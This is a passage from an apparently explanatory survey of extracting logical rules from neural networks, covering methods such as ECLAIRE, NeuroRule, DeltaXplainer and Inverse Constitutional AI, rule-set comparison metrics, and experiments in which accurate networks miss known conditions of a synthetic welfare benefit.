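The arithmetic in step 3 is rarely this simple. In practice, the method also checks the training examples and drops any group of links that isn't needed for any of them. The rules can therefore omit a link that matters only for cases outside the training set, even though a query might have revealed its effect.

Towell and Shavlik tested the method on two DNA tasks. On splice junctions, the points where cells cut out superfluous DNA, the extracted rules agreed with the network on 93% of the training examples, compared with 86% for the exhaustive approach. For promoters, the method reduced a network of 3,000 links to rules that fit in a small table. The method works only on networks that KBANN has built, because networks with an arbitrary starting structure violate its assumptions.

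### Deeper networks

Espinosa Zarlenga, Shams and Jamnik (2021), in *Efficient Decompositional Rule Extraction for Deep Neural Networks*, put M-of-N in a third, "eclectic" class that mixes the two approaches. Their method, ECLAIRE, is decompositional and works on networks with any number of hidden layers.

For each hidden layer, ECLAIRE records the activations for every training case and runs C5.0, the successor to C4.5, to learn rules that predict the network's output from those activations. One such rule might be "if unit 3 is above 0.2 and unit 7 is below 0.5, then high risk". A doctor can't interpret a condition on unit 3, so ECLAIRE next marks which training cases meet all of the rule's conditions and runs C5.0 again to predict those marks from the original features. The resulting rules, which use features such as age or smoking, replace the rule about units. ECLAIRE then combines the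 rules from all layers into one set, and they vote on each case.

Methods before ECLAIRE, such as DeepRED, translated every condition separately and then multiplied out the combinations, whose number can grow exponentially. On one small artificial task, a version of DeepRED produced about 9,150 rules on average, while ECLAIRE produced 87.

Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues also ran plain C5.0 twice on each task, once on the true labels and once on the network's outputs for the same cases. Pisano and colleagues had proposed this comparison a year earlier, but Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues wanted only baselines for ECLAIRE. The table gives percentages for four of the six tasks.

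| Task | Network accuracy | C5.0 on labels: accuracy | C5.0 on outputs: accuracy | C5.0 on outputs: fidelity | ECLAIRE: accuracy | ECLAIRE: fidelity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| XOR (artificial) | 96.6 | 52.6 | 52.6 | 53.0 | 91.8 | 91.4 |
| Breast cancer subtype | 97.9 | 91.1 | 92.7 | 93.0 | 94.1 | 94.7 |
| Particle detection (MAGIC) | 86.3 | 81.6 | 82.8 | 85.4 | 84.6 | 87.4 |
| Letter recognition | 95.0 | 63.1 | 60.8 | 60.3 | 55.7 | 55.7 |

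The XOR task shows a serious weakness in the two-run comparison. Each case has ten random numbers between 0 and 1, and the label is "yes" if exactly one of the first two is above one half. Neither number alone helps predict the label, so a greedy learner can't find a good first condition. The network learned the task almost perfectly, but both runs of C5.0 produced only a default answer. The two rule sets match exactly, but neither describes the task or the network.

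On letter recognition, the extracted rules miss much of what the network does. The network identifies 95% of letters correctly, but no rule set in the table matches its output on much more than 60% of them. If a condition is missing from those rules, it is much more likely that the extraction lost it than that the network never learned it.

Trieu and Son (2026), in *xDNN(ASP)*, keep the hidden layers in the extracted rules. Their system works backwards from the output and writes an answer set program, the kind of program that ILASP learns, with one level of rules for each layer. In their smallest example, a network with two yes-or-no inputs has learned to output 1 when exactly one input is on. The top rule gives class 0 if a certain unit in the second hidden layer is at or below −0.372. That condition holds if a unit in the first hidden layer is at or below 0.223 or above 0.746. The bottom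 rules give the low value when both inputs are off and the high value when both are on. The program assigns class 1 in all other cases.

They then tested the system on two artificial datasets. The first was the ten-feature XOR task that Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues had used. Five networks reached accuracies between 95.1% and 96.3%, the programs extracted from them reached between 92.6% and 94.0%, and a decision tree learned from the data reached 84.4%. In the second, a harder version where the label depends on three features, the networks reached 90.3% to 92.3%, the extracted programs 80.7% to 83.4%, and the tree 52.3%. The extra relevant feature increased the average accuracy lost in extraction from about 2 percentage points to about 9.

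Only a few hidden units appeared often in the extracted rules, so Trieu and Son trained a network with 10 hidden units instead of 128 on the harder task. The smaller network was just as accurate, at 92.1%. But the extracted program grows with the network, and they concede that a person may find it hard to inspect.

They also claim high fidelity, by which they mean that the rules' accuracy is close to the network's. This is much weaker than case-by-case agreement. By this definition, Rule A would have perfect fidelity to the model in the ten-patient table, although the two disagree on four patients.

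A network can also be trained so that its weights translate exactly into logic. *Łukasiewicz Neural Networks Extended* (Leandro, 2026) does this by pushing all weights towards −1, 0 or 1 during training and using units whose output stays between 0 and 1. A unit that adds two yes-or-no inputs and subtracts 1 is then on only if both inputs are on, which makes it an "and". Without the subtraction, it is an "or". On MONK-3, a standard artificial benchmark, one such network reduced to a formula with two features, body shape and jacket colour, and was 97.2% accurate. An auditor can't apply this method to an existing model, because the network must be trained with these restrictions from the start.

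None of these decompositional experiments involved a transformer, the type of network behind current language models.

### Explaining the network or improving on it

Towell and Shavlik also checked how often their rules agreed with the network when it was right and when it was wrong. On splice junctions, the rules matched 95% of the network's correct answers but only 31% of its mistakes. On promoters, the figures were 98% and 10%. The promoter task has only two possible answers, so the rules were right whenever they disagreed with a mistake, and they therefore corrected nine in ten of the network's mistakes.

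When extracted rules don't reproduce a network's mistakes, an auditor loses most of the evidence of what the network failed to learn, but the usual fidelity score barely drops. For example, if a network is right on 95 of 100 cases, rules that reproduce all 95 correct answers and none of the five mistakes still have a fidelity of 95%.

In 2004 Zhi-Hua Zhou called explaining a network rule extraction *for* neural networks, and getting better rules about the data rule extraction *using* neural networks. Zhou argued that nobody should demand both fidelity and accuracy at once. When the network gets a case wrong, a rule set can't be both faithful to the network and correct on that case.

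Rules extracted from a network can outperform it because simplification removes some of what the network has memorized. Towell and Shavlik found support for this explanation in their data, where the rules lost some accuracy on the training examples but did relatively better on new ones. When they changed the training method so that the networks memorized less, the networks did as well as the rules.

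*NeuroRule* (Kodavanti, Shahrzad and Miikkulainen, 2026) extracts rules from a neural network using EVOTER, a system that evolves rule sets from labelled data. EVOTER keeps a population of 100 candidate sets, scores each by the share of cases on which it reproduces the label, and recombines and mutates the better ones for 200 generations. NeuroRule runs the same process with the same settings but replaces the labels with the network's outputs. Any difference between the two resulting rule sets therefore comes from the target or from chance.

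The experiments used three clinical datasets, each split into typical and extreme cases. Typical cases have all their continuous measurements in the middle 80%, 90% or 95% of the data. The network trained only on typical cases. The table gives accuracy against the true labels, in percent, averaged over ten runs.

| Dataset and split | Typical: network | Typical: EVOTER | Typical: NeuroRule | Extreme: network | Extreme: EVOTER | Extreme: NeuroRule |
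|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breast cancer, 80% | 100.0 | 94.4 | 94.7 | 75.9 | 89.2 | 90.9 |
| Breast cancer, 90% | 97.9 | 91.9 | 93.8 | 88.7 | 90.8 | 93.8 |
| Breast cancer, 95% | 92.5 | 87.5 | 89.9 | 98.7 | 92.7 | 93.3 |
| Heart disease, 80% | 88.8 | 89.8 | 90.0 | 77.7 | 84.2 | 82.9 |
| Heart disease, 90% | 88.0 | 86.8 | 87.6 | 74.4 | 81.5 | 84.4 |
| Heart disease, 95% | 90.2 | 89.1 | 88.6 | 71.9 | 83.2 | 85.7 |
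| Diabetes, 80% | 74.9 | 72.7 | 72.0 | 69.2 | 67.9 | 70.0 |
| Diabetes, 90% | 72.6 | 70.8 | 71.2 | 69.7 | 68.8 | 70.6 |
| Diabetes, 95% | 72.6 | 71.6 | 72.1 | 71.7 | 70.5 | 70.8 |

The network was the most accurate on typical cases in eight of the nine rows, but the rules NeuroRule extracted from it were more accurate than the network on extreme cases in seven. Kodavanti and colleagues conclude that the rules capture general principles that also apply to unfamiliar cases.

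Fidelity on these cases is not reported, but the difference in accuracy limits how high it can be. If a rule set is 15 percentage points more accurate than a network, the two must disagree on at least 15% of cases, so fidelity is at most 85%. On the extreme breast cancer cases in the 80% split, the network was wrong 24.1% of the time and the rules were 15 points more accurate, so the rules must have been right on more than three fifths of the cases that the network got wrong. A hospital that wants predictions for unusual patients should therefore prefer the rules, but an auditor who relied on them to learn how the network treats those patients would miss most of its failures.

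NeuroRule's rules were more accurate than EVOTER's in 15 of the 18 comparisons in the table, although half of the 18 margins are under one percentage point. Kodavanti and colleagues think the network smooths out errors in the labels, which makes its outputs easier to learn from than the labels themselves. If so, EVOTER's rules may contain conditions that only fit noise. NeuroRule's rules would lack those conditions, and it would be a mistake to count them as something the network failed to learn.

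In another experiment, Kodavanti and colleagues tested what happens when the original data are no longer available. They gave the network random inputs, drawn from the full range of each feature, and evolved rules from its outputs. The rules' accuracy on typical heart disease cases in the 80% split fell from 90.0% to 83.5%. They suggest that the network behaves badly where it had little training data and that the rules reproduced this behaviour. Rules that describe a network's bad behaviour should be less accurate, so the drop could be useful to an auditor. But the rules may also just describe the network less well, and accuracy alone can't separate the two explanations.

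When Kodavanti and colleagues also rewarded brevity, the average rule set for breast cancer in the 80% split shrank from about 39 conditions to 1.5, with no loss of accuracy on typical cases. A rule set with one or two conditions is excellent for a doctor who has to use it, but it leaves out nearly everything else that the network might respond to, so a condition's absence from it is only weak evidence that the network ignores that condition.

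### Rules over concepts for language models

Companies increasingly use language models as judges that grade text, for example as harmful or harmless. Rules based on single words don't describe such a judge well, because "kill" has different meanings in a threat and in a question about computer processes. *Interpreting LLM-as-a-Judge Policies via Verifiable Global Explanations* (Gajcin, Miehling and colleagues, 2025) extracts rules whose conditions are concepts such as "violent language" or "culinary context".

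The method starts by explaining individual decisions. In one example, a judge wrongly labels a cook's question about cutting the heads off fish as harmful. A second language model proposes concepts that support "harmful" and concepts that support "harmless". LIME estimates which words pushed the judge toward each label, here "cut off" for "harmful" and "fish" and "cooking" for "harmless". A verifier, also a language model, discards any concept that those words don't support. The resulting explanation is that the judge chose "harmful" *because of* cutting off heads and distressing imagery, *despite* the culinary context and the genuine inquiry.

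A program called GloVE then combines many such explanations. It groups similar concepts, has a language model suggest names for each group, and keeps the name that follows from the most concepts in the group. After several rounds, it extracts rules of the form "harmful if A, despite B or C". Such a rule applies to a text that contains A and at least one of B and C.

Gajcin and colleagues tested GloVE on two judges, Granite Guardian and LlamaGuard, and compared it with GELPE, an earlier method that learns a decision tree over individual words. The table shows fidelity in percent.

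| Dataset | Granite Guardian: GloVE | Granite Guardian: GELPE | LlamaGuard: GloVE | LlamaGuard: GELPE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AgentHarm | 88 | 61 | 93 | 97 |
| BeaverTails | 71 | 71 | 73 | 73 |
| HarmBench | 98 | 34 | 97 | 99 |
| OpenAI moderation | 83 | 71 | 57 | 68 |
| SafeRLHF | 84 | 56 | 70 | 61 |
| SimpleSafetyTests | 95 | 22 | 97 | 99 |
| XSTest | 74 | 52 | 60 | 63 |

The highest scores, on HarmBench and SimpleSafetyTests, are weak evidence that the extracted rules are good, because both datasets consist of harmful requests. A single rule that labeled every request "harmful" would also agree with a competent judge almost every time. XSTest is a better test because it mixes harmful requests with harmless ones that sound alarming. On XSTest, GloVE's rules matched Granite Guardian on 74% of prompts and LlamaGuard on 60%. For LlamaGuard, the word-based tree did at least as well as GloVE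 on six of the seven datasets.

The rules also gave people little help in predicting a judge's verdicts. Eighteen participants each saw ten XSTest prompts and guessed the verdict. Those with GloVE's rules were right 60% of the time and those with GELPE's rules 58%, compared with 50% for random guessing. The difference between the two groups was not statistically significant, though participants rated GloVE's rules as more useful.

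The second language model supplies the concepts, so if the judge relies on something that model never proposes, no rule will include it.

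## Comparing the two rule sets

Pisano and colleagues proposed the comparison as one step in a longer procedure for repairing a model:

1. Train a black box on labelled data.
2. Rewrite the labelled data as logical facts and run an induction program on them, which gives the reference rules.
3. Replace the labels with the black box's outputs and run the same program again, which gives the extracted rules.
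4. Look for discrepancies between the two sets.
5. Write any rule the model has failed to learn as a logical constraint, and train the model with that constraint.

Steps 2 and 3 use the same program because switching programs could in itself change the rules. Pisano and colleagues also want every step to use the same logical language, so that a rule found in step 4 can serve as a constraint in step 5 without translation. For images and sound, they warn that mistakes in turning the data into features make the induced rules more likely to differ from the black box's real behaviour.

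Some earlier systems explained a network with rules drawn only from its training data. Pisano and colleagues object that such rules describe how the network would behave if training had gone perfectly. Step 3 is meant to capture the training errors that these rules miss.

### Turning a rule into a training penalty

A logical constraint is either true or false, but a neural network learns by gradually lowering a number, the loss, which measures how wrong its outputs are. Software for step 5 therefore converts the constraint into a penalty and adds it to the loss:

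total loss = prediction loss + weight × penalty

Suppose a bank wants its model to approve every loan applicant with a guarantor, someone who promises to repay if the borrower can't. The network gives each applicant an "approve" score and a "reject" score. For applicants with a guarantor, a simple penalty is the amount by which the "reject" score exceeds the "approve" score. If the scores are 0.9 for "reject" and 0.1 for "approve", the penalty is 0.8. It is zero when "approve" has the higher score. Training with this penalty pushes the network towards approving these applicants but doesn't guarantee that it will.

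Pisano and colleagues also let experts write their own constraints instead of taking them from the reference rules, either to cover situations missing from the data or to correct a bias in it. This matters because a reference rule can be harmful. If a network had missed the dangerous asthma rule in the pneumonia records, it would have learned that rule in step 5.

A later version of the procedure avoids that problem. *Symbolic Knowledge Extraction and Injection from/into Sub-symbolic Predictors* (Sabbatini, Agiollo and colleagues, 2022) describes a "train-extract-fix-inject" loop in which data scientists compare the extracted rules with their own expectations. A doctor would probably object to the asthma rule immediately. But people can only notice that a rule is missing if they already know it, whereas reference rules may include some that nobody had thought of.

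### The test on congressional votes

Pisano and colleagues built a prototype and tested it on the voting records of 435 members of the US Congress, using their positions on 15 issues to tell Democrats from Republicans. They trained a neural network that reached 95% accuracy on a held-out fifth of the data. They used NTP for induction and the tool DL2 for constraints. NTP is a program that learns logical rules by the same kind of gradual adjustment that trains neural networks.

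From the network's outputs, NTP induced four rules. Two of them, in simplified notation, were:

`democrat(X) :- opposesFeeFreeze(X), supportsBudgetResolution(X).`
`republican(X) :- supportsFeeFreeze(X), opposesTestBan(X).`

The first condition in each refers to a proposed freeze on physicians' fees. To check the rules, Pisano and colleagues trained a C4.5 decision tree on the original data and found that it also relied mainly on the fee-freeze vote.

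They never carried out the comparison in step 4, which would have required running NTP on the true party labels and comparing the resulting rules with the extracted ones. The decision tree came from a different learner, and they used it only to confirm the most important condition.

For the second half of the test, they trained a new network with a deliberately false constraint, that anyone who opposes the fee freeze is a Republican. Accuracy fell to 44%. The network labelled all 35 Republicans in the held-out data correctly, but it labelled 49 of the 52 Democrats as Republicans. The rules that NTP induced from this network's outputs all had "Republican" as their conclusion, and one began with opposition to the fee freeze.

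Pisano and colleagues conclude that induction can reveal a fault and that constraints can change a model's behaviour. Both conclusions hold for this case, but it was an easy one. They knew which fault to look for, and anyone would have suspected a problem from the 44% accuracy. They also used the constraint to create an error rather than to repair one found by the comparison. A more useful test would involve a gap that is not known in advance and barely affects accuracy.

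### Wording, cases and logic

Step 4 needs a way to decide whether two rules match. The simplest is to compare their wording. The Dice-Sørensen index does this for whole rule sets:

Dice = 2 × (number of shared rules) / (rules in set 1 + rules in set 2)

The overlap score is 1 if the two rule sets are identical and 0 if they share no rules. It counts "age > 60" and "age > 61.5" as different rules, even though they are nearly the same. Margot and Luta (2020), in *A New Method to Compare the Interpretability of Rule-based Algorithms*, address this by dividing each numerical feature into bins that hold equal shares of the cases and replacing every threshold with its bin number. The two age rules then match if 60 and 61.5 fall in the same bin, but even closer thresholds can fall in different bins.

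Margot and Luta use the Dice index to measure how much an algorithm's rules change when it learns from a different sample. They split the training data in half at random and ran each algorithm on both halves. On six datasets, SIRUS, a learner designed for stability, scored between 0.97 and 1. RuleFit, which takes its rules from a large collection of trees, scored between 0.11 and 0.27. An investigator could therefore learn almost nothing about the model from a Dice index of 0.2 between RuleFit's reference rules and its extracted rules, because the rules RuleFit learns from two halves of the same data differ about as much. The investigator can measure this baseline before comparing the rule sets.

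Another method is to compare the cases that two rules cover. The Jaccard index is

Jaccard = (cases covered by both rules) / (cases covered by at least one)

In the table of ten patients, Rule A ("over 60 and smoker") covers patients 1 to 5, and Rule B ("over 70") covers patients 1, 2, 6 and 7. Both rules cover two of these seven patients, so the index is 0.29. The index ignores the rules' wording but depends on the sample. If two rules cover the same recorded patients, one may still cover a new patient that the other does not.

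A rule set entails a rule if it gives the rule's conclusion for every possible case that meets the rule's conditions, so entailment doesn't depend on a sample. "Over 60 means high risk" entails "over 70 means high risk", but the second doesn't entail the first because it doesn't cover a patient aged 65. An investigator therefore has to test each reference rule against the extracted set and each extracted rule against the reference set.

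Entailment also exposes redundant rules. One of the four rules from the first congressional network was

`democrat(X) :- opposesFeeFreeze(X), supportsMxMissile(X), supportsBudgetResolution(X).`

Anyone who meets these three conditions already counts as a Democrat under the shorter rule quoted earlier. The fourth rule adds two conditions to the Republican rule in the same way, so the four rules amount to two. Comparing their wording would count them as four separate findings. The weakness of entailment is that rules that nearly match still fail the test. If the model's threshold is 61 and the reference threshold is 60, the test fails even if only one patient in a hundred is between those ages.

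### Missing, distorted and added rules

Discrepancies fall into three types. A *missing* rule is a reference rule with no counterpart among the extracted rules. A *distorted* rule is a reference rule whose extracted counterpart has a different condition, threshold or conclusion. An *added* rule appears only in the extracted set.

The type of difference can depend on how strictly the investigator matches rules. Rule B looks like a distorted version of Rule A, with a higher age limit and no smoking condition. But if a match requires a Jaccard index of at least 0.5, the two rules count as unrelated, and the report will list Rule A as missing and Rule B as added.

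Missing and distorted rules are the natural places to look for gaps in what the model learned. An added rule may describe a mistake the model makes, a real pattern in the labels that the rule learner missed, or the model's behaviour on invented cases absent from the data. For each rule, the next step is to look at what the model does with the cases that rule covers.

### The thirty applicants

A model can miss a whole rule and still look accurate, as an invented example shows. Of 1,000 loan applicants in a bank's records, 400 have a high income and no previous default, and 20 of those 400 also have a guarantor. Among the other 600, 30 have a guarantor. The bank approved the 400 and anyone with a guarantor, while the model approves only the 400.

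| Group | Applicants | Bank | Model |
|---|---|---|---|
| High income, no default, guarantor | 20 | approve | approve |
| High income, no default, no guarantor | 380 | approve | approve |
| Other applicants with a guarantor | 30 | approve | reject |
| Other applicants without a guarantor | 570 | reject | reject |

A good learner would induce two reference rules from the bank's decisions:

`IF income = high AND default = no THEN approve`
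`IF guarantor = yes THEN approve`

A rule learner would induce only the income rule from the model's outputs. The missing guarantor rule is a real gap in what the model learned, because the model rejects people who qualify for approval under that rule.

The model is 97% accurate, with errors on only 30 applicants. The guarantor rule covers 50 applicants, and the model agrees with it on 20 of them, or 40%. This does not show that the model has partly learned the rule, because all 20 also qualify under the income rule. On the 30 applicants whom only the guarantor rule covers, the model never agrees with it. An investigator should therefore check each rule on the cases that no other rule covers. This check requires the reference rules and the model's predictions, but no extracted rules.

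The comparison can also miss a gap because the reference set is incomplete. If the learner discards rules that cover fewer than 60 cases, it drops the guarantor rule. Each set then contains only the income rule, and the Dice index is 1 despite the gap. A limit of 40 can have the same effect in a learner that removes cases as it goes, as in sequential covering. Once the income rule has removed its 400 applicants, only 30 with a guarantor are left. The bank's 30 unexplained approvals would still lower the accuracy of the reference rules to 97%, but in real data they would look much like noise. Pisano and colleagues accept that induction will miss some of a model's errors, and a minimum coverage limit is one way this can happen.

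Correlated features cause the opposite problem, a discrepancy between the rule sets when the model has no gap. Suppose the bank's files also record whether the application has a second signature, and that all 50 applicants with a guarantor have one and nobody else does. A second model has learned to approve all 430 people the bank approved, but the rule learner happens to describe its behaviour with "if second signature, then approve". The table compares each model's extracted rules with the reference rules.

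| Extracted rules | Dice index (wording) | Jaccard index (all approvals) | Entail the guarantor rule? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income rule only | 0.67 | 0.93 | No |
| Income rule and signature rule | 0.50 | 1.00 | Only if every guarantor signs |

Comparing the rules by their wording makes the model that rejects 30 applicants look closer to the reference than the model that makes no mistakes. Margot and Luta acknowledge that their own score has this weakness. If a dataset contains the same feature twice, two rules can have different conditions but apply to the same cases. Margot and Luta suggest comparing which cases the rules cover, rather than their wording.

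The Jaccard index ranks the two models correctly, but 0.93 is a high score for a model that has missed one of two rules. The score is high because it mostly reflects the 400 applicants who qualify by income. Comparing single rules makes the missing rule easier to detect. The guarantor rule and the income rule share 20 of 430 applicants, an index of 0.05, so the income rule is no substitute for the guarantor rule.

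Even with a Jaccard index of 1, the investigator can't tell from the recorded cases whether the second model responds to the guarantor or to the signature, because no applicant has one without the other. The investigator would have to invent applicants who have only one of the two and test the model on them.

### Learning rules for the disagreements

Matching one rule set against another is unnecessary if a learner can describe the disagreements directly. Rida, Lesot and colleagues (2023), in *Dynamic Interpretability for Model Comparison via Decision Rules*, do this for pairs of models. Their method, DeltaXplainer, takes two classifiers *f* and *g* that answer yes or no, and gives each case a new label:

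Δ(*x*) = 1 if *f*(*x*) ≠ *g*(*x*), and 0 otherwise

It pools the training data of both models, computes this label for every case, and trains a decision tree to predict it. Each branch that ends in "disagree" becomes a rule. The method merges repeated tests on the same feature, so "A > 10, A ≥ 30 and A ≤ 50" becomes "A between 30 and 50". The user sets only the minimum number of cases at the end of a branch. A higher minimum gives fewer, broader rules.

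Rida and colleagues designed the method to show what changes when a company retrains a model on newer data. They trained one random forest on the first part of a dataset, then altered the second part and trained another forest on the whole dataset. To alter the second part, they added slight noise to some features, shuffled feature values between cases, or shifted some features by a fixed amount. The table gives averages over ten runs on electricity-price data. Precision is the share of predicted disagreements that are real, and recall is the share of real disagreements that the rules find.

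| Alteration | Minimum cases per branch | Rules | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noise | 1 case | 61.5 | 39% | 39% |
| Noise | 1% of cases | 2.0 | 52% | 25% |
| Noise | 10% of cases | 0 | – | – |
| Shuffling | 1 case | 549.6 | 55% | 51% |
| Shuffling | 1% of cases | 30.3 | 57% | 51% |
| Shuffling | 10% of cases | 2.6 | 60% | 47% |
| Shift | 1 case | 45.0 | 86% | 84% |
| Shift | 1% of cases | 7.5 | 86% | 82% |
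| Shift | 10% of cases | 0.9 | 56% | 88% |

The method works well after a shift, because the affected cases lie close together and a few rules can isolate them. Noise, by contrast, scatters small disagreements across the data. With a 1% minimum, the rules for the noisy data find only a quarter of the disagreements, yet their accuracy is 95% because the two models agree on most cases.

On artificial loan data, the method produced four rules after a shift in age, salary and education. All four apply to applicants with salaries above about 170,825, and one applies only to those over age 129. The shift had created these impossible ages, so the rule correctly identified the cause of the disagreement.

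Rida and colleagues compared only trained models with each other, but the same procedure could compare a model with its labels. If the true label replaces *g*(*x*), Δ(*x*) is 1 wherever the model is wrong. For the bank, the tree would separate the 30 rejected applicants with a guarantor from everyone else. If each branch had to contain at least 50 cases, the tree could isolate only the whole group of 50 with a guarantor, and its rule would be correct for 30 of them. With a minimum of 60, it could not isolate that group at all, so its rules would miss the gap, as the reference rules did.

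This approach yields only one set of rules, so it avoids the problem of wording. But it shows where the model is wrong without identifying the rule it failed to learn, and it treats every mislabelled case as a disagreement. To compare behaviour on invented cases, which have no labels, an investigator could use the reference rules as the second classifier, because they return an answer for any input.

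### Written principles for preferences

People who train language models often collect *preference data*, in which an annotator reads two answers to the same question and picks the better one. The data rarely include the reason for the choice. *Inverse Constitutional AI* (Findeis, Hüllermeier and colleagues, 2024) induces the reasons as written principles, such as "select the more polite output". A list of such principles is called a constitution, after a training method in which a language model judges answers by principles written by people.

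Their algorithm resembles a rule learner, with a language model doing much of the work:

1. The language model looks at single pairs of answers, with the annotator's choice, and proposes principles that would explain it.
2. A clustering program groups principles that mean nearly the same thing.
3. The algorithm keeps one principle from each group at random.
4. The language model applies each principle to each pair and votes for the first answer, the second answer or "not relevant".
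5. The algorithm drops principles that don't help to predict the choices or that apply to fewer than 10% of pairs. It ranks the rest by correct votes minus incorrect votes and keeps the top few.

Step 5 has the same weaknesses as the rule learners described earlier. The bank's guarantor rule covers 5% of applicants, so a 10% minimum would remove it. The ranking uses the same difference that Cohen criticized in IREP, so a broad principle with many mistakes can rank above a narrower one with none.

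Findeis and colleagues tested a constitution by giving it to a language model and measuring how often the model reproduced the original choices. In one experiment, they reversed the choices in a set of human judgements, so that the worse answer was always marked as preferred. GPT-4o agreed with 27% of the reversed choices without a constitution. When given a constitution induced from 65 reversed choices, it agreed with 66% of a separate set of 65.

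The same principle can also be tested on several datasets. "Select the response that emphasizes neutrality over providing information" matched 58% of the choices it applied to in PRISM, a collection of conversations about values and controversial topics. On Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare chatbots, it matched only 41%. Findeis and colleagues stress, however, that a principle can fit annotators' choices without having caused them, and that several constitutions may fit equally well.

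The last point is a problem for anyone who induces one constitution from human choices and another from a model's choices, then compares the lists. A principle may be absent from the model's list only because the algorithm found another that worked as well. It is safer to fix the principles in advance and measure each one on both sets of choices. Findeis, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025), in *Feedback Forensics*, do this with a list of traits such as verbosity and formality. A language model marks which answer in each pair shows more of a trait, and a score called strength measures how well those marks match an annotator's choices:

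strength = κ × relevance

Relevance is the share of pairs in which the trait favours one answer. Cohen's kappa (κ) measures agreement beyond chance, and here it equals twice the agreement rate minus 1. If a trait is relevant to 80% of pairs and matches the annotator's choice in 70% of those, κ is 0.4 and the strength is 0.8 × 0.4 = 0.32. A negative value means the annotator tends to choose against the trait.

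They applied this to 10,000 conversations from the MultiPref dataset, each judged by two human experts, two non-experts and GPT-4-Turbo. The table shows the traits on which the annotators differed most.

| The chosen answer tends to be... | Experts | Non-experts | GPT-4-Turbo |
|---|---|---|---|
| more verbose | 0.30, 0.32 | 0.37, 0.37 | 0.38 |
| more structured in format | 0.22, 0.23 | 0.25, 0.26 | 0.29 |
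| more formal | 0.10, 0.11 | 0.12, 0.13 | 0.17 |
| more concise | −0.26, −0.27 | −0.31, −0.32 | −0.32 |
| fuller of bold and italics | 0.16, 0.15 | 0.16, 0.17 | 0.21 |

None of these preferences is missing or reversed in GPT-4-Turbo. Most are somewhat stronger than in people, which makes them mild distortions. Findeis and colleagues suggest that the model may follow simpler rules of thumb than human annotators, and that non-experts may follow simpler ones than experts. The list covers mostly style, so the model could lack a human preference for a subtle point of law, for example, without affecting any row.

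*DSArena* (2026) compares people with models in a similar way. It gave three language models 500 pairs of data analyses that people had already judged. For each of nine measurable features, it calculates how often people chose the analysis that scored better on that feature, then subtracts the models' average rate. If people chose the better-scoring analysis 70% of the time and the models averaged 55%, the gap would be 15 percentage points.

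Written principles have the further difficulty that terms such as "more polite" have to be interpreted, whereas a formal rule such as "age > 60" means the same to any program. Clifford, Amir and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in Constitutional Preference Reconstruction*, found that when two different language models applied the same principle to the same pair, and both considered it relevant, they chose the same answer 73% of the time. The figure within a single model was 80.5%.

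A constitution also doesn't specify what to do when its principles conflict. Clifford and colleagues used the same principles to reach verdicts in two ways, by giving a language model the whole list and by taking a majority vote of the separate principles. The two methods agreed on only 73% of pairs. Removing weak principles early and rewriting mediocre ones raised agreement to 78%. A difference between human and model constitutions therefore means little unless the same language model interprets both and the same method is used to reach verdicts.

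The answers annotators see also limit which principles can appear. If the two answers are always equally polite, annotators' choices can't reveal a preference for politeness. In *What's In My Human Feedback?*, Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026) therefore separate the preferences a dataset can measure from those its annotators express. They find candidate features with a sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks a text's numerical representation into many features, only a few of which are active at a time.

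People and models may also have different information about the same answers. *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data* (2026) found that language models penalize inconsistent citations differently from people, and that superficial features such as a citation's year can sway the models. It recommends giving models access to the cited documents, since human judges can look them up. A model that has never seen a source can't tell that an answer misquotes it, even if the model has learned that misquotation is bad.

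## Accurate models that miss a known condition

An investigator can be certain that a model has missed a rule only if they know which rules produced the labels, which is rarely possible with real records. Some researchers in AI and law have therefore written the rules themselves, generated cases that follow them, and trained neural networks on the cases alone.

### A benefit with six conditions

Bench-Capon (1993), in *Neural Networks and Open Texture*, invented a welfare benefit for pensioners who visit a husband or wife in hospital. Applicants qualify only if they meet all six conditions:

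1. They are at least 60 (women) or 65 (men).
2. They paid contributions in at least four of the last five years.
3. They are married to the patient.
4. They are not absent from the UK.
5. They have no more than £3,000 in capital.
6. They live within 50 miles of the hospital if the patient is an in-patient, or at least 50 miles away if the patient is an out-patient.

The conditions depend on 12 features. Each case also has 52 noise features, which Bench-Capon added to see whether irrelevant information would mislead a network. Half of the 2,400 training cases met every condition, and the other 1,200 were refusals. For each condition, Bench-Capon built 200 refusals that failed it and set their other features at random.

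Networks with one, two and three hidden layers classified 99.25%, 98.90% and 98.75% of 2,000 new cases correctly. Bench-Capon then took applicants who met the other five conditions and varied their age from 0 to 100. A network that had learned the age condition would start awarding the benefit at 60 for women and 65 for men. The networks with one and two hidden layers awarded it at every age. The network with three hidden layers, the least accurate of the three, responded to age and sex, but it set the age limits far too low and put them 15 years apart instead of five. All three networks ignored the distance condition.

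### Why four conditions are nearly enough

The networks could ignore two conditions because most refused applicants failed on several. Consider the 400 refusals built to fail on age or distance, and suppose that each of the other four conditions also fails half the time by chance. Half of the 400 applicants are then not married to the patient, half of the remaining 200 are abroad, and so on:

400 × ½ × ½ × ½ × ½ = 25

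A network that applies only those four conditions is therefore wrong on 25 of the 2,400 cases, an accuracy of 98.95%. One condition identifies 700 of the 1,200 refusals, two identify 1,000, three identify 1,125 and four identify 1,175. That leaves only 25 cases from which to learn the last two conditions, and each of them also contains 52 irrelevant numbers.

Steging, Renooij and Verheij (2021), in *Discovering the Rationale of Decisions*, repeated the experiment with modern software and averaged 50 runs. In their version, random values fail the capital condition about 70% of the time and the contributions condition about 81% of the time. An applicant generated to fail on age or distance has a 1.4% chance of passing the other four conditions, so a network could ignore age and distance and still be about 99.8% accurate.

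### Test sets that isolate one condition

Steging and colleagues call data of this kind *type A*. Refused applicants in type A data fail at least one condition, and 4.1 on average. In *type B* data, every refused applicant fails exactly one condition, so a network can't rely on other failed conditions to reach the right answer.

They also built a test set of 40,000 cases for each of the two suspect conditions. Every applicant in the age-gender set meets the other five conditions, so only age and sex determine the outcome. Likewise, only condition 6 determines the outcome in the patient-distance set. A network that applied the other conditions but ignored age would award the benefit to everyone in the age-gender set and be right 42.5% of the time. A network that ignored distance would be right on 50% of the patient-distance set.

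The table shows the accuracy of networks with one hidden layer, in percent.

| Training data | Type A test | Type B test | Age-gender test | Patient-distance test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2,400 type A cases | 99.0 | 72.4 | 52.1 | 50.1 |
| 50,000 type A cases | 99.8 | 81.0 | 60.2 | 64.4 |
| 2,400 type B cases | 96.1 | 90.5 | 86.4 | 85.8 |
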